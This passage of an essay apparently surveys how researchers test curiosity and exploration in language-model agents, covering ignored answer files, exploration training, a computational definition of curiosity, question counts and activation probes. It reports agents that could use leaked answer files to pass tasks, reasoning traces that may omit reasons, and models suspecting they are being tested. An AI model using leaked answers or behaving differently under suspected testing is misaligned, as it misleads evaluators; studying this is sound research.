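| Jobs on a computer's command line | 79–81% of attempts | 37–50% |
| Repairing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks such as email and calendars | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues also measured what happens over several attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and uses the answer in c of them, the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one use is

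$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that used the answer in 2 of 10 attempts would score 0.2 for one attempt and about 0.78 for five. On the everyday tasks, one model used the answer in 6.3 percent of attempts, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 41.5 percent of tasks. A tester who watched a single attempt at each task would therefore underestimate the range of the model's inclinations.

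To check whether the agents avoided the answer because they suspected a trap, the researchers had another model read the reasoning the agents wrote after seeing it. The model found no such case. Usually the agent didn't mention the answer, or mentioned it and moved on. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its reasons. The agents were also able to use the answers. When the researchers told one model to find the file and run it, it did so in 95 percent of attempts, and its success rate on the command-line tasks rose from 56 to 82 percent.

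How often agents used the answer also depended on conditions that have little to do with what they value. On the command-line tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the grid, used the answer in 11 percent of attempts when it reasoned briefly and 37 percent when it reasoned at length. Telling it to explore and investigate every file it found raised its rate from 23 to 37 percent. On the software tasks, giving agents an extra tool for editing files made them less likely to use the answers they saw. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

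Engländer and colleagues say that these agents lack *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This is different from terminal curiosity. The answers were useful, so even an agent that wanted only to finish its task should have opened them. An agent that ignored them failed to see their relevance or act on it, but we can't tell from this whether it also values knowledge for its own sake. If an agent turns down useless information, a tester should therefore check that it takes similar information when it is useful, because the refusal may only mean that the agent wasn't paying attention.

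Training can affect how curious an agent appears. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in simulated worlds without a task and asked them to explore for up to 100 steps. An agent's score was the share it discovered of a preset list of places, objects and other facts. Agents whose training had rewarded only finished tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places. Agents also rewarded for how much they discovered explored more widely and did better on later tasks. An agent's score may therefore show only whether its training rewarded exploration.

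Models can also explore in a directed or a random way. *Directed exploration* means trying an option because one knows little about it, while *random exploration* means varying one's choices without regard to what one might learn. Counting how often a model tries new options would not distinguish the two. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that basic language models explored more randomly than people in lever games. Letting models write out their reasoning before each choice made their exploration more directed. But when the levers' payoffs changed over time, even these models did almost no directed exploration.

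### Defining curiosity by what an agent computes

Because such different processes can produce similar behavior, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose to define curiosity by what an agent computes. On their definition, a curious agent meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- What it observes during a task improves those predictions.
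- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its *context*, the text that the model can currently use.

Curiosity in its open-ended form also requires the agent to choose for itself what to investigate.

Amayuelas and colleagues compare two agents studying a new material. One produces many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show under each one, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them. Both may run many experiments, but Amayuelas and colleagues count only the second as curious. They argue that most current language-model agents are like the first, because they vary their outputs and gather text but don't choose actions based on what they would learn from them.

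The definition correctly excludes the earlier examples of the program with the entropy bonus, which never chose a lever to improve a prediction, and the habit of collecting keys. It doesn't separate terminal from instrumental curiosity as easily, because a purely instrumental agent may also choose an experiment when it expects to learn something that will help with a later decision.

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a behavioral test for the third condition. The tester offers two actions with similar value for the task, one more informative than the other, and sees whether the agent prefers the informative one. The tester then disables the agent's internal reward for learning and checks that the preference disappears. The result depends on how the tester calculates the value for the task. A purely instrumental agent should be indifferent if the calculation includes all later uses of the information,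 but an instrumental agent will pass if the calculation leaves them out. The second step is straightforward in a program whose designers added a reward for learning, but nobody knows whether an ordinary language model has such a reward, or where to find it.

The fourth condition is also debatable. People with severe amnesia can still wonder what is in a box, but the definition would exclude an agent that kept nothing from its discoveries, even if it gave something up in the erasure test for an answer it would forget before it could use it.

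One objection to applying the definition to language models is that they learn within a conversation. Their internal settings stay fixed, but their predictions improve as they read more about the case. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two conditions, but reply that it doesn't by itself make a model choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The first part of the reply may be true of many models, but it needs evidence. The researchers cite the study of ignored answers, which measured whether agents acted on what they found, not whether their predictions improved.

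They are more cautious about systems whose relevant computations may be hidden inside a neural network, and say we should conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated in these systems, not that they lack it. This standard is sensible, but it leaves open what motivates most language models until someone devises better tests.

### Counting questions

Measures of behavior are much easier to apply. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) scored a model as curious if its reply to a statement included a question asking for information. If someone mentions football rituals in Brazil, asking about popular traditions counts, but saying "I'm intrigued" and then describing the rituals doesn't.

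Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted questions more finely. They used a language model to classify questions that assistants had asked in four public collections of conversations, one of which contained replies written by people playing the assistant. Human checkers agreed with the model 92 percent of the time about which questions were curious. Only 17 to 28 percent sought explanations, examined assumptions or explored alternatives. Many of the others asked for details needed to complete a task or offered to continue.

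Borah and colleagues say they measure observable behavior and don't attribute an inner state to the models. Their categories would be poor evidence of such a state. The question "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, but its main purpose may be to help the user think. Training could also change how often models ask questions, regardless of what they value. In a follow-up study, people usually preferred direct answers, so training a model to please users might make it ask fewer questions.

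In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a language-model agent that weighs how much a question would improve its decision against the burden on the user. They tested it in the guessing game Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The agent's questions are instrumental by design, but a measure that counted every request for information would rate it as curious. It would therefore make a good control for any test based on asking questions. The test should find that the agent stops asking once the answers can no longer affect its decision.

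Question counts are useful for comparing how models treat their users. The definition based on computation more closely describes the process that produces a question, but researchers mostly don't know enough about a model's workings to apply it.

### What a tester of software can control

Testing software has some advantages over testing animals. A bird that turns down an offer will remember it when the next one comes, and may be hungrier or more tired by then. A tester can give each offer to a fresh copy of the same model, so no copy has learned from an earlier offer. The tester can also repeat one situation many times and change only what the model must give up to accept the offer.

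Resetting memory can test whether a model keeps what it learns. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest clearing the context while leaving any stored notes, then clearing both. If the model's predictions stay accurate after the first reset but not the second, the notes preserved what it had learned.

A tester can also set the horizon, the number of choices an agent has left. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, in which people choose between two slot machines after seeing a few results from each. They then make one free choice in some games and six in others. With one choice left, nothing they learn can help them later. Researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game, when people have the same information but different horizons. A tester can show two copies of a language model exactly the same results and change only the horizon.

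Testing what a model will give up to learn something is harder, because the loss may not matter to the model. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, borrowed a method from animal research. They let language models move between four rooms and read letters on different themes, then added costs and rewards to see whether these changed where the models went. The models' choices often agreed with their stated preferences, though more consistently for some models than others. Tagliabue and Dung assume that these choices reflect preferences and not, for example, a tendency to please people. The models were also meant to answer the letters, so a preference for one room could be a preference for a kind of conversation rather than for learning.

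Finally, testers can look inside a model. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The programs could identify about three-quarters of the squares from activations recorded before the model reasoned about its move. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some would match by chance, but the result suggests that many of the mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from another goal. This addresses part of the problem that Bellot and colleagues raised, that an observer who sees only behavior may not know what an agent believes. A tester could similarly look for signs that a model buying a useless signal expects to use it. But when Arghal and colleagues changed activations in single layers, the model's choices didn't change, so the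 information a tester can read inside a model may not drive its behavior.

The greatest remaining uncertainty is whether a model believes the rules. A tester can truthfully say that no further decisions will follow, but the model may still act as if more will come, because they usually did in training. *EconEvals* (2025) examined a related possibility, that some models explored too little because they expected a task to end early. Telling a model that it had 100 attempts didn't solve the problem, and adding that only its best result would count raised its exploration score just from 0.23 to 0.28. Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, which gives them another reason to doubt what the tester says.

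A tester can ask a model to predict what will happen after its last choice, or show it many earlier rounds in which the rules held. A model that predicts correctly has understood the rules, but it may still buy useless information out of habit, as GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys in grids where it could see there was no door.
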